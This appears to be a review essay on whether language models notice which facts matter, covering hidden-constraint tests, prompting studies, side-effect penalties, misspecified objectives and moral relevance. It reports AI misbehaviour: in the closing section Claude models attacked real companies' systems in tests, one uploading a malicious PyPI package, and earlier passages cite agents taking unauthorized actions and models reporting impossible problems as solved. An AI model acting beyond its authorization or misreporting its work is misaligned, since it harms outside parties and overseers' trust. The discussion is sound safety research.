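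Selectivity gives both errors equal weight, but one is often worse than the other. Someone who drives to buy a gift card wastes a little petrol, while someone who walks to the car wash has to go home again for the car. Suppose that missing a constraint is five times as bad as applying one needlessly, and that a user asks one question of each kind. The expected loss is then 5 × 0 + 0.18 = 0.18 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5 × 0.036 + 0.121 = 0.30 for DeepSeek R1. Under these assumptions, Claude Opus 4.6 is the better adviser, although it is less selective. But the harm from needless caution is not always small, and a model that applies constraints regardless of the situation hasn't worked out what matters in it.

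Models can make the same error when they grade answers. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 480 replies from the minimal-pairs test. When its instructions described the constraint from the original question, it marked 95 of the 96 correct replies to the constraint-free questions as wrong. When it was given only the question, the correct answer and the reply, its grades matched those of the researchers' program on all 480. Grading with the first set of instructions would have made the models appear to over-apply constraints far more than they did.

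### Instructions that seem to help

Heejin Jo, an independent researcher, noticed that an interview-coaching program had answered "drive" when ordinary chat assistants answered "walk". To find out which instructions made the difference, Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times under each of six conditions, with the car wash 100 metres away:

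| Instructions | Correct answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Act as an expert adviser | 0 |
| Adviser, with facts about the user and the car | 6 |
| Adviser, with the STAR method | 17 |
| Adviser, with STAR and the facts | 19 |
| All of these, with further background | 20 |

STAR, a technique for answering job-interview questions, required the model to write the situation, task, action and result in that order. In all 17 correct replies, the model described the task in terms of the car, such as getting it to the car wash, while in the three wrong ones it described the task in terms of the person. A language model generates each word from the text so far, so once it has written that the car must get to the car wash, "drive" is a natural continuation.

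The facts about the user included that the car was parked in the driveway at home, but they helped much less than STAR, so having the relevant facts in the input was not enough for the model to use them. The model also had the background knowledge. Without any instructions it was wrong every time, but it corrected itself in 19 of the 20 cases when Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user walked, although that question almost gives away the answer.

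A second study, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), used the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the short STAR instructions, the model answered correctly in all 100 trials. The coaching program's current instructions contained the same STAR method among more than 60 lines of other text. With those instructions, the model answered correctly in none of 20 trials for one user profile and in six of 20 for another.

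Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to answer before it reasons. In one separate trial, the model first recommended walking, then worked through the STAR steps, identified that the car had to be there and ended by recommending driving. But the main results fit this explanation less well. Jo searched the 20 trials without a correct answer for phrases about the car having to be there and found none, even after the model's answer. Unlike the short instructions, the long ones also told the model to act as a job candidate. The study shows that a real product can lose the benefit of STAR, but not which part of the instructions is responsible.

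### What paired scoring does to these gains

Driving was the right answer in all of Jo's trials, so an instruction that made the model recommend driving to everyone, even someone buying a gift card, would have scored 100 per cent. The task descriptions are some evidence that STAR did more than this, but a version of the problem without the constraint would be a much better test.

Li and colleagues ran such a test on three other instructions. They told four models to think step by step, to list the conditions necessary to reach the goal, or to divide the goal into steps. Selectivity improved by a statistically reliable amount in only one of the twelve comparisons, when DeepSeek R1 gained 0.04 from dividing the goal into steps.

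In the 500-prompt test, the instruction to list necessary conditions increased the share of prompts that GPT-5.4 answered correctly all ten times from 66 to 75 per cent. On the minimal pairs, however, it hardly affected accuracy when the constraint applied, while GPT-5.4 more often applied constraints needlessly and its selectivity fell by 0.04. The two tests differ in several ways, so this doesn't prove that the earlier gain wasn't real.

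Li and colleagues also asked the models to imagine that the most prominent place or resource in the question was unavailable. DeepSeek R1 then began to answer as if the constraint always applied, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to 0.53, the largest change. Its accuracy on questions with the constraint barely changed, so an ordinary test would not have detected the fall in selectivity.

These results do not refute Jo's, because the four models already got at least 87 per cent of the constraint questions right and had little room to improve, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had started from zero. Li and colleagues also did not test STAR. But their results are a good reason not to treat a large gain on one kind of question as evidence that a model has become better at judging relevance.

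### Noticing a problem and carrying on

In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tried to separate noticing a constraint from acting on it. They wrote 1,145 requests for help with plans that cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, refuelling an electric car at a petrol station or paying with a photograph of banknotes. The requests also contain numbers that could lead a model to start calculating. To pass, a model has to point out the problem and not go along with the plan.

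Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models tested, but passed only 55 per cent of the time. GPT-5.5 passed 45 per cent, and eight models scored below 30 per cent. These figures exaggerate how often models fail in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues kept only requests that a model had failed while they were building the test.

GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, noticed the problem and declined in 27 per cent of cases, but in another 44 per cent it noticed the problem and helped with the impossible plan anyway. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were 55 and 13.5 per cent. Wu and colleagues report that GLM-5.1 complied 86 per cent of the time after noticing the problem, but they leave out the cases in which it noticed and declined. Including those lowers the figure to at most 62 per cent, which is still high. Models behaved similarly in the engineering problems in which they pointed out an impossible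 reading and then reported the problem as solved.

Wu and colleagues then asked four of the models about the underlying fact, without the surrounding task, in the cases where they had noticed the problem but complied. All four answered correctly more than 90 per cent of the time, so they mostly had the necessary knowledge but gave it too little weight in the original task.

*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) argues that the network's internal activity contains the information that a constraint applies, but that this information doesn't reach the part of the calculation that determines the answer. One way to test this is to copy the activity from a run in which the prompt states the constraint into a run in which the prompt leaves it unstated. If the answer becomes correct, and the same change doesn't make answers wrong on questions without the constraint, the problem was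 in using the information. The paper's conclusion that instructions in the prompt cannot repair the failure seems too strong, given Jo's 100 correct answers out of 100, although Jo tested only one question and never removed the constraint.

When the prompt states the constraint, the model doesn't have to infer it, so any remaining errors come from how the model uses it. In Li and colleagues' minimal pairs, all ten models scored at least 95 per cent once a clause was added saying, for example, that the couch was too heavy to carry. Other questions have proved harder. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes 500 everyday choices in which the prompt states the decisive constraint. Gemini answered 3.6 per cent of them wrongly, GPT 8.8 per cent, Claude 16.2 per cent and DeepSeek's chat model 36.4 per cent. On 211 of the questions, at least one of the four models failed.

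Wu and colleagues found that telling a model to first check whether a task is possible substantially improved the scores of both models they tried. But every request in their test is impossible, so they could not measure whether the instruction also makes models reject sound requests. It might, since three of the four models in Yang and Wang's retest solved fewer sound problems when the reply format drew attention to flaws.

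### Ignoring what does not matter

A system could notice every hidden constraint and still fail because irrelevant material distracts it. In 2023, Shi and colleagues used mathematics problems to show that this happened easily to the models of the time.

Li and colleagues tested the same ability more recently with their minimal pairs, adding an irrelevant clause to the questions, such as one about the couch's light grey fabric cover. The clause changed accuracy by at most 2.3 percentage points in any of the ten models, so by mid-2026 one harmless detail in a short question had little effect on them.

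Details that point to a wrong answer are harder to ignore. In Wu and colleagues' test, models avoided fewer traps of all four kinds when the request contained more irrelevant numbers. Those requests may also have been harder in other ways. But the contrast with the fabric cover makes sense, because a distance of 50 metres suggests walking, while the colour of a couch doesn't suggest how to get it home. Asking how well a model ignores irrelevant text in general may therefore be misleading.

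Long inputs cause a further problem, because the relevant part may be a small fraction of the whole. In 2024, Levy and colleagues kept the task the same while varying the input length, and found that models' reasoning got worse from about 3,000 tokens, far fewer than the models could accept. Liu and colleagues found that models used information best when it was near the beginning or end of a long input and worst in the middle. The models in both studies are now old. In 2025, Wang and Sun reported that models became steadily worse at retrieving a piece of information as competing information accumulated, and that telling them to focus helped only a little.

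In 2026, language models could still miss facts in long inputs. For example, the model behind R3Con read all of *Dracula* and missed some of the deaths on the ship. That was as much a failure to notice relevant facts as a failure to ignore irrelevant ones, and a single wrong total isn't enough to tell the two apart.

A test with a long prompt may measure how many relevant instructions a model can follow at once, rather than how well it ignores irrelevant material. Jaroslawicz and colleagues gave 20 leading models up to 500 instructions at once, all relevant and each requiring a particular word in the reply. With all 500, even the best models followed only 68 per cent. The ability to follow many instructions together matters when a task has many constraints.

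### Asking which facts matter

In the 2025 test about the route to the library, Oka asked the models outright which facts affected the route and which they could ignore. The test is a version of the frame problem, but recall of what philosophers have written about that problem seems unlikely to explain much of the result. The prompt asks the model to act as a city guide and doesn't mention the frame problem, robots or bombs, and a model that had never read Dennett could answer it. So the test does measure how well models judge relevance, but its prompt hints that some of the facts don't matter, while the car wash question gives no such hint.

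The grading is a bigger weakness. Oka used a single grader, ChatGPT-4o, which was one of the 13 models tested. The grader did not have the models' names, but it had no answer key either, and its six criteria included how clear the explanations were. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6 points out of 60, ChatGPT-4o 47.0, Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0. Differences of a few points between these models could easily reflect the grader's preference for certain writing styles. That preference can't explain the much larger gap between these models and the small open models, none of which averaged more than 28.

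Oka's test covers noticing, ignoring and, when the new facts arrive, some weighting. Neither it nor the tests of hidden constraints cover stopping, because the model receives the whole situation in one or two messages. It never has to decide whether to look for an eleventh fact about the city or ask where the car is.

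## When what matters depends on someone else's values

A hidden constraint affects whether users get what they asked for. Someone who walks to the car wash, for example, can't wash the car there. But people also care about many things that don't affect their stated goal. If someone asks a robot for tea while a baby is asleep in the next room, a robot that bangs the cupboard doors will make tea just as well as a quiet one. In decision-theoretic terms, the baby is relevant only if the robot's scores for outcomes include the baby's sleep, which the person who wanted tea didn't mention.

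People rarely mention preferences that the world already satisfies. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, point out that these preferences are easy to forget. For example, nobody thinks to ask for an unbroken vase while the vase is standing on the table. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares designers of AI systems with people who draft contracts, who also struggle to turn everything they want into workable terms. Prompts to language models are incomplete in the same way. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) calls a prompt a "lossy projection" of what the user wants, because it omits unstated requirements and options the user had already rejected.

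### Side effects and the frame problem

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that earns a reward for moving a box across a room with a vase of water in the way. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over whenever that is quicker. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot might also damage the walls or short out an electrical socket, and nobody can list every such accident. An objective that covers one part of the world implicitly gives no weight to the rest, so the robot may do a lot of damage for a tiny gain.

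In a footnote, they wrote that this seemed related to the frame problem. But designers need a short way to state what the robot *should* leave unchanged, and solving the logical frame problem doesn't provide one. With Reiter's axioms, a robot could deduce that its route will break the vase, but it would take that route anyway if broken vases didn't affect its score.

One of their suggestions was to penalize change itself. But a robot that avoids every difference from the starting state will also try to stop people from changing things. The designer could instead compare the results of the robot's actions with what would have happened if it had done nothing, though suddenly doing nothing can be dangerous if the robot is carrying a heavy box. The size of a change also depends on how one describes the world, a difficulty that Fodor's fridgeons also raised. A spinning fan is always changing if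 the robot records the position of its blades, but not if it records only that the fan is on.

Researchers then developed more refined penalties. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) proposed penalizing a robot for making states of the world harder to reach, as it does when it breaks a vase. The method in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) penalizes changes in the robot's ability to achieve another, randomly generated goal. A single random goal was enough for the robot to avoid many side effects and still complete its task. Neither method requires a list of fragile objects, but both also discourage irreversible changes that people want, such as cooking an egg.

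Agents based on language models still have harmful side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and checked whether they did anything the user had not authorized, such as writing to the wrong person. The models committed violations in 15.2 per cent of runs overall and 38.8 per cent of runs with ambiguous tasks. Violation rates differed by a factor of up to 4.7 between models with similar completion rates, so a high completion rate is little evidence that an agent is careful. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term "harmful success" for cases where an agent completes the task but causes harm, and warns that users may overlook the harm because the task appears to have gone well.

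### What happens to a feature the objective omits

Breaking a vase causes a limited loss, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that the loss from a misaligned AI can be unlimited under certain conditions.

Suppose a person cares about two features of the world, a and b, which share ten units of some resource:

value = ln a + ln b, where a + b = 10

The robot's objective includes only a, and the world starts with one unit of a and nine of b:

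| a | b | Value to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | −4.61 |

At first the robot helps, because the person has too little of a. An even split is best for the person, but the robot continues past it because it can still increase a. Once a exceeds 9, the person is worse off than at the start, and the value falls without limit as b approaches zero. Anyone who monitored only the robot's objective would see steady improvement.

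Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community, but put only two of these in the objective. In the model, users' limited attention forces a trade-off between the four. Whichever two the designers choose, the total value eventually falls below where it started.

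The general result relies on four assumptions:

- The features compete, so the robot eventually has to reduce one to increase another.
- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.
- At least one omitted feature can fall far enough to do serious harm before it reaches its minimum.
- The objective never changes, and the robot keeps pushing it towards its maximum.

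Any of these can fail. If the features don't compete, the robot has no reason to reduce the omitted one, though it may still do so by accident. If something keeps b from falling below 2, the value in the example can't fall below 2.77 once the robot has passed the even split. The size of the loss also depends on the shape of the value function. If the value were √a + √b, losing all of b would reduce it by 29 per cent, from 4.47 at the even split to 3.16.

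Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider two ways to prevent the harm. The first is for the robot to keep every omitted feature constant, so that any improvement in a suitable objective is an improvement for the person. But the robot would have to know what the omitted features are, which is the same difficulty as with the vase. The second is for the person to keep updating the objective. At the start of the example, a little more of *a* is worth nine times as much as the same amount of *b*, so the person should ask for *a*, then stop the robot at the even split. This is reliable only if the robot doesn't waste resources, change the world faster than the person can react, or interfere with the person's ability to change the objective.

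### Objectives that omit nothing

Including every feature in the objective would not guarantee safety either. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) report Neth's objection that an objective could include everything people care about and still be simpler than their values. They show that such objectives can also be catastrophic.

In the simplest example from Cross and colleagues, an agent controls a railway junction with two approaching trains. People give a value of 0.9 to both trains going straight, 0.7 or 0.4 to only one turning, depending on which, and 0 to both turning, because they would crash. The agent agrees with people about the first three outcomes but gives the crash a value of 1, so a powerful enough agent will cause it. Cross and colleagues prove that if people regard no outcome as perfect, limiting the share of outcomes on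 which the agent disagrees with them can't rule out such an agent unless the limit allows no disagreement. This shows that a catastrophic agent could pass the check, but not that training is likely to produce one.

Even a small error in weighting a person's goals can lead a system to neglect the one that matters most to them. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which an agent's objective rewards a useful intermediate step one twentieth as much as the final goal. After reaching the goal, the agent must wait a long time before it can earn anything more, so it earns the most reward by staying at the intermediate step forever.

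*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which almost any fixed objective that scores outcomes leads to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough. Under the same conditions, random behaviour is harmless, and limiting the agent's abilities by the right amount produces good results. In the example with a and b, a robot able to move only four units from b to a would have stopped at the even split, even though its objective was wrong.

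### Inferring preferences from a room

Shah and colleagues looked for unstated preferences in the state of the world. By the time a robot arrives in a house, the people living there have usually arranged things as they like them.

Suppose Alice has crossed a room ten times, and that someone who didn't care about the vase there would have had a 50 per cent chance of walking into it on each trip. If Alice didn't care, the vase would have had about a one in a thousand chance of surviving. If the robot initially thinks she is equally likely to care or not, finding the vase intact should make it about 99.9 per cent sure that she cares. Shah and colleagues' program applies similar reasoning to many possible preferences at once, by working out what Alice could have done before the robot arrived and which preferences best explain the state of the room.

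They compared this program with three others in small simulated worlds:

| Test | Follows only the stated goal | Penalizes every change | Penalizes making states harder to reach | Infers Alice's preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase on the way to a door | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Avoid breaking a moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Pick apples without being asked | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
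| Put a battery in the train without being asked | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Avoid a vase far from Alice's usual route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

In the second test, the program that penalized every change immediately broke the train to keep it in place. The last test shows the main weakness of inferring preferences. If Alice never went near the vase, it would have survived whether or not she cared about it, so its condition is no evidence of her preferences. The program that inferred preferences avoided this vase when it assumed Alice could have started anywhere in the room. But the problem remains for anything people have never had to protect. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which people need but did not put there.

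Their program also relied on pre-selected candidates, because they had supplied the rules of each world and the features, such as the number of broken vases. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) replaced the hand-written features with learned ones, but concluded that the state of the world can't completely replace other information about what people want. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats the state of the world as one of several kinds of evidence, which also include the rewards and punishments people give.

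### Values as filters of relevance

Language models have another source of evidence, because people's writing reveals a great deal about their values. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that this is how these models avoid the frame problem. He describes values as "relevance filters" that determine which parts of an overwhelmingly complex world deserve attention. An animal, for example, notices food and predators and largely ignores the background. According to Heylighen, a language model learns human values along with human knowledge, so harmful or bizarre ideas are unlikely to come up at all.

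Heylighen uses this to reject the orthogonality thesis, the view that an agent could combine any level of intelligence with any goal. An agent with a single goal, such as making paperclips, would have to evaluate every possible sequence of actions by its effect on paperclips, and there are far too many. Even a chess game with 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has about 4 × 10^88 sequences. He thinks a language model asked for an efficient paperclip factory would never suggest using human flesh as a raw material.

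A system may well need some values to determine what matters, but it doesn't follow that those values have to be good. A burglar looking at a house quickly notices the open window and the absence of a dog, and ignores the roses. The burglar's values filter the scene as effectively as the owner's. The chess example doesn't fully support Heylighen's claim either, because chess programs use shortcuts to pursue the single goal of winning, and an agent could use shortcuts to pursue a bad goal.

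A filter can also hide what other people value. Suppose a user asks for the cheapest way to get rid of old paint, and the cheapest way pollutes a river that people downstream drink from. If the system mentions the river but gives it too little weight, the user can object, but if the filter removes it, the user may never realize anything is missing.

Heylighen acknowledges that evolved filters make mistakes, such as when an animal eats a sweet fruit that is poisonous, but argues that natural selection removes organisms that make such mistakes systematically. This works because the animal that eats the fruit is the one that dies. When a system's mistakes harm someone else, neither the system nor its user has to suffer for them. Heylighen also says that developers and users select AI systems for pleasing their users, to the point of flattery. That pressure would favour a filter that lets through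 what the user cares about, but would do much less to favour one that lets through what matters to other people the system affects.

His example of the paperclip factory is plausible because people have written so much about why killing is wrong, but they write less about things everyone takes for granted. The agents that exceeded their authority with emails and calendars had also learned from human text, so absorbing human values from text is not enough to prevent such mistakes.

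### Finding the morally relevant details

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can pick out what matters morally. The paper noted that in most such tests, the story's writer has already picked out much of what matters by leaving out irrelevant details and using words such as "steal" or "lie". Someone who finds an injured person in the street has to notice the injury and disregard the day of the week without this help.

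In the first experiment, six models and 22 members of the public responded to 12 stories from published tests. They identified the morally relevant features, divided 100 points between them by importance, explained why each mattered, reached a judgement and said what else they would want to know. Then 590 other people compared pairs of responses. The second experiment used 12 new stories, written without morally loaded language, in which the relevant features were buried among irrelevant details. It also included responses from professional philosophers, and 586 people made the comparisons.

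The table gives Kilov and colleagues' statistical estimates of how often people would judge the model better than the member of the public at identifying the relevant features. A figure of 50 per cent would mean that the two were equally good.

| Model | Published stories | New stories with buried features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
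| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Four of the six models beat the public on the published stories, but none did on the new ones, and three did worse. On the new stories, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash were also worse than the public at weighting the features. No model differed clearly from the public in explaining why features mattered or in reaching a conclusion, so the models were weak mainly at selecting and weighting features.

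The buried details may not fully explain the reversal, because the models could have seen the published stories in training but not the new ones. The human standard was also fairly high, since Kilov and colleagues used only the best of several human responses to each story. But GPT-4o may have had an advantage in the second experiment, because the researchers had used it to rewrite the stories. The philosophers did no better than the public, but without an answer key, this might mean either that they had no special skill at this task or that the people comparing the responses couldn't recognize it. All six models are now old, so the reversal is better evidence about how to design such tests than about current models.

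Even a good list of features may not reflect how a model will act. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes Haas and colleagues' concern that a model could imitate the form of moral reasoning without having stable commitments.

### Noticing evidence without acting on it

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Whether those systems were real mattered a great deal to their owners, even though it made no difference to completing the exercise.

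Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result the model had received, without the rest of the record. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be from real systems. During the incident, the model's written reasoning clearly identified only about 1 per cent as signs of the real internet. The model could therefore recognize the evidence, but it usually discounted or ignored it while working on the task.

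To test whether noticing the evidence would have been enough to stop the model, Anthropic reran it from just before it committed to the upload. Making the evidence clearer raised the share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent. But the model continued to act outside the test environment in about 45 per cent of runs, whether or not the evidence was clearer. It gave up the original route to the upload only when a line in the results stated outright that the host was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22 per cent of runs.

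These experiments show that the model could mention a decisive fact without giving it enough weight to change its actions. They don't establish what the model believed, since its written reasoning may not reflect everything that affected its behaviour. The reruns also started from edited records, and Anthropic used language models to classify the results. In the tests, the models had been told to carry out cyberattacks, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

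In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 did recognize that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target and the model could reach it from the test network. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often.
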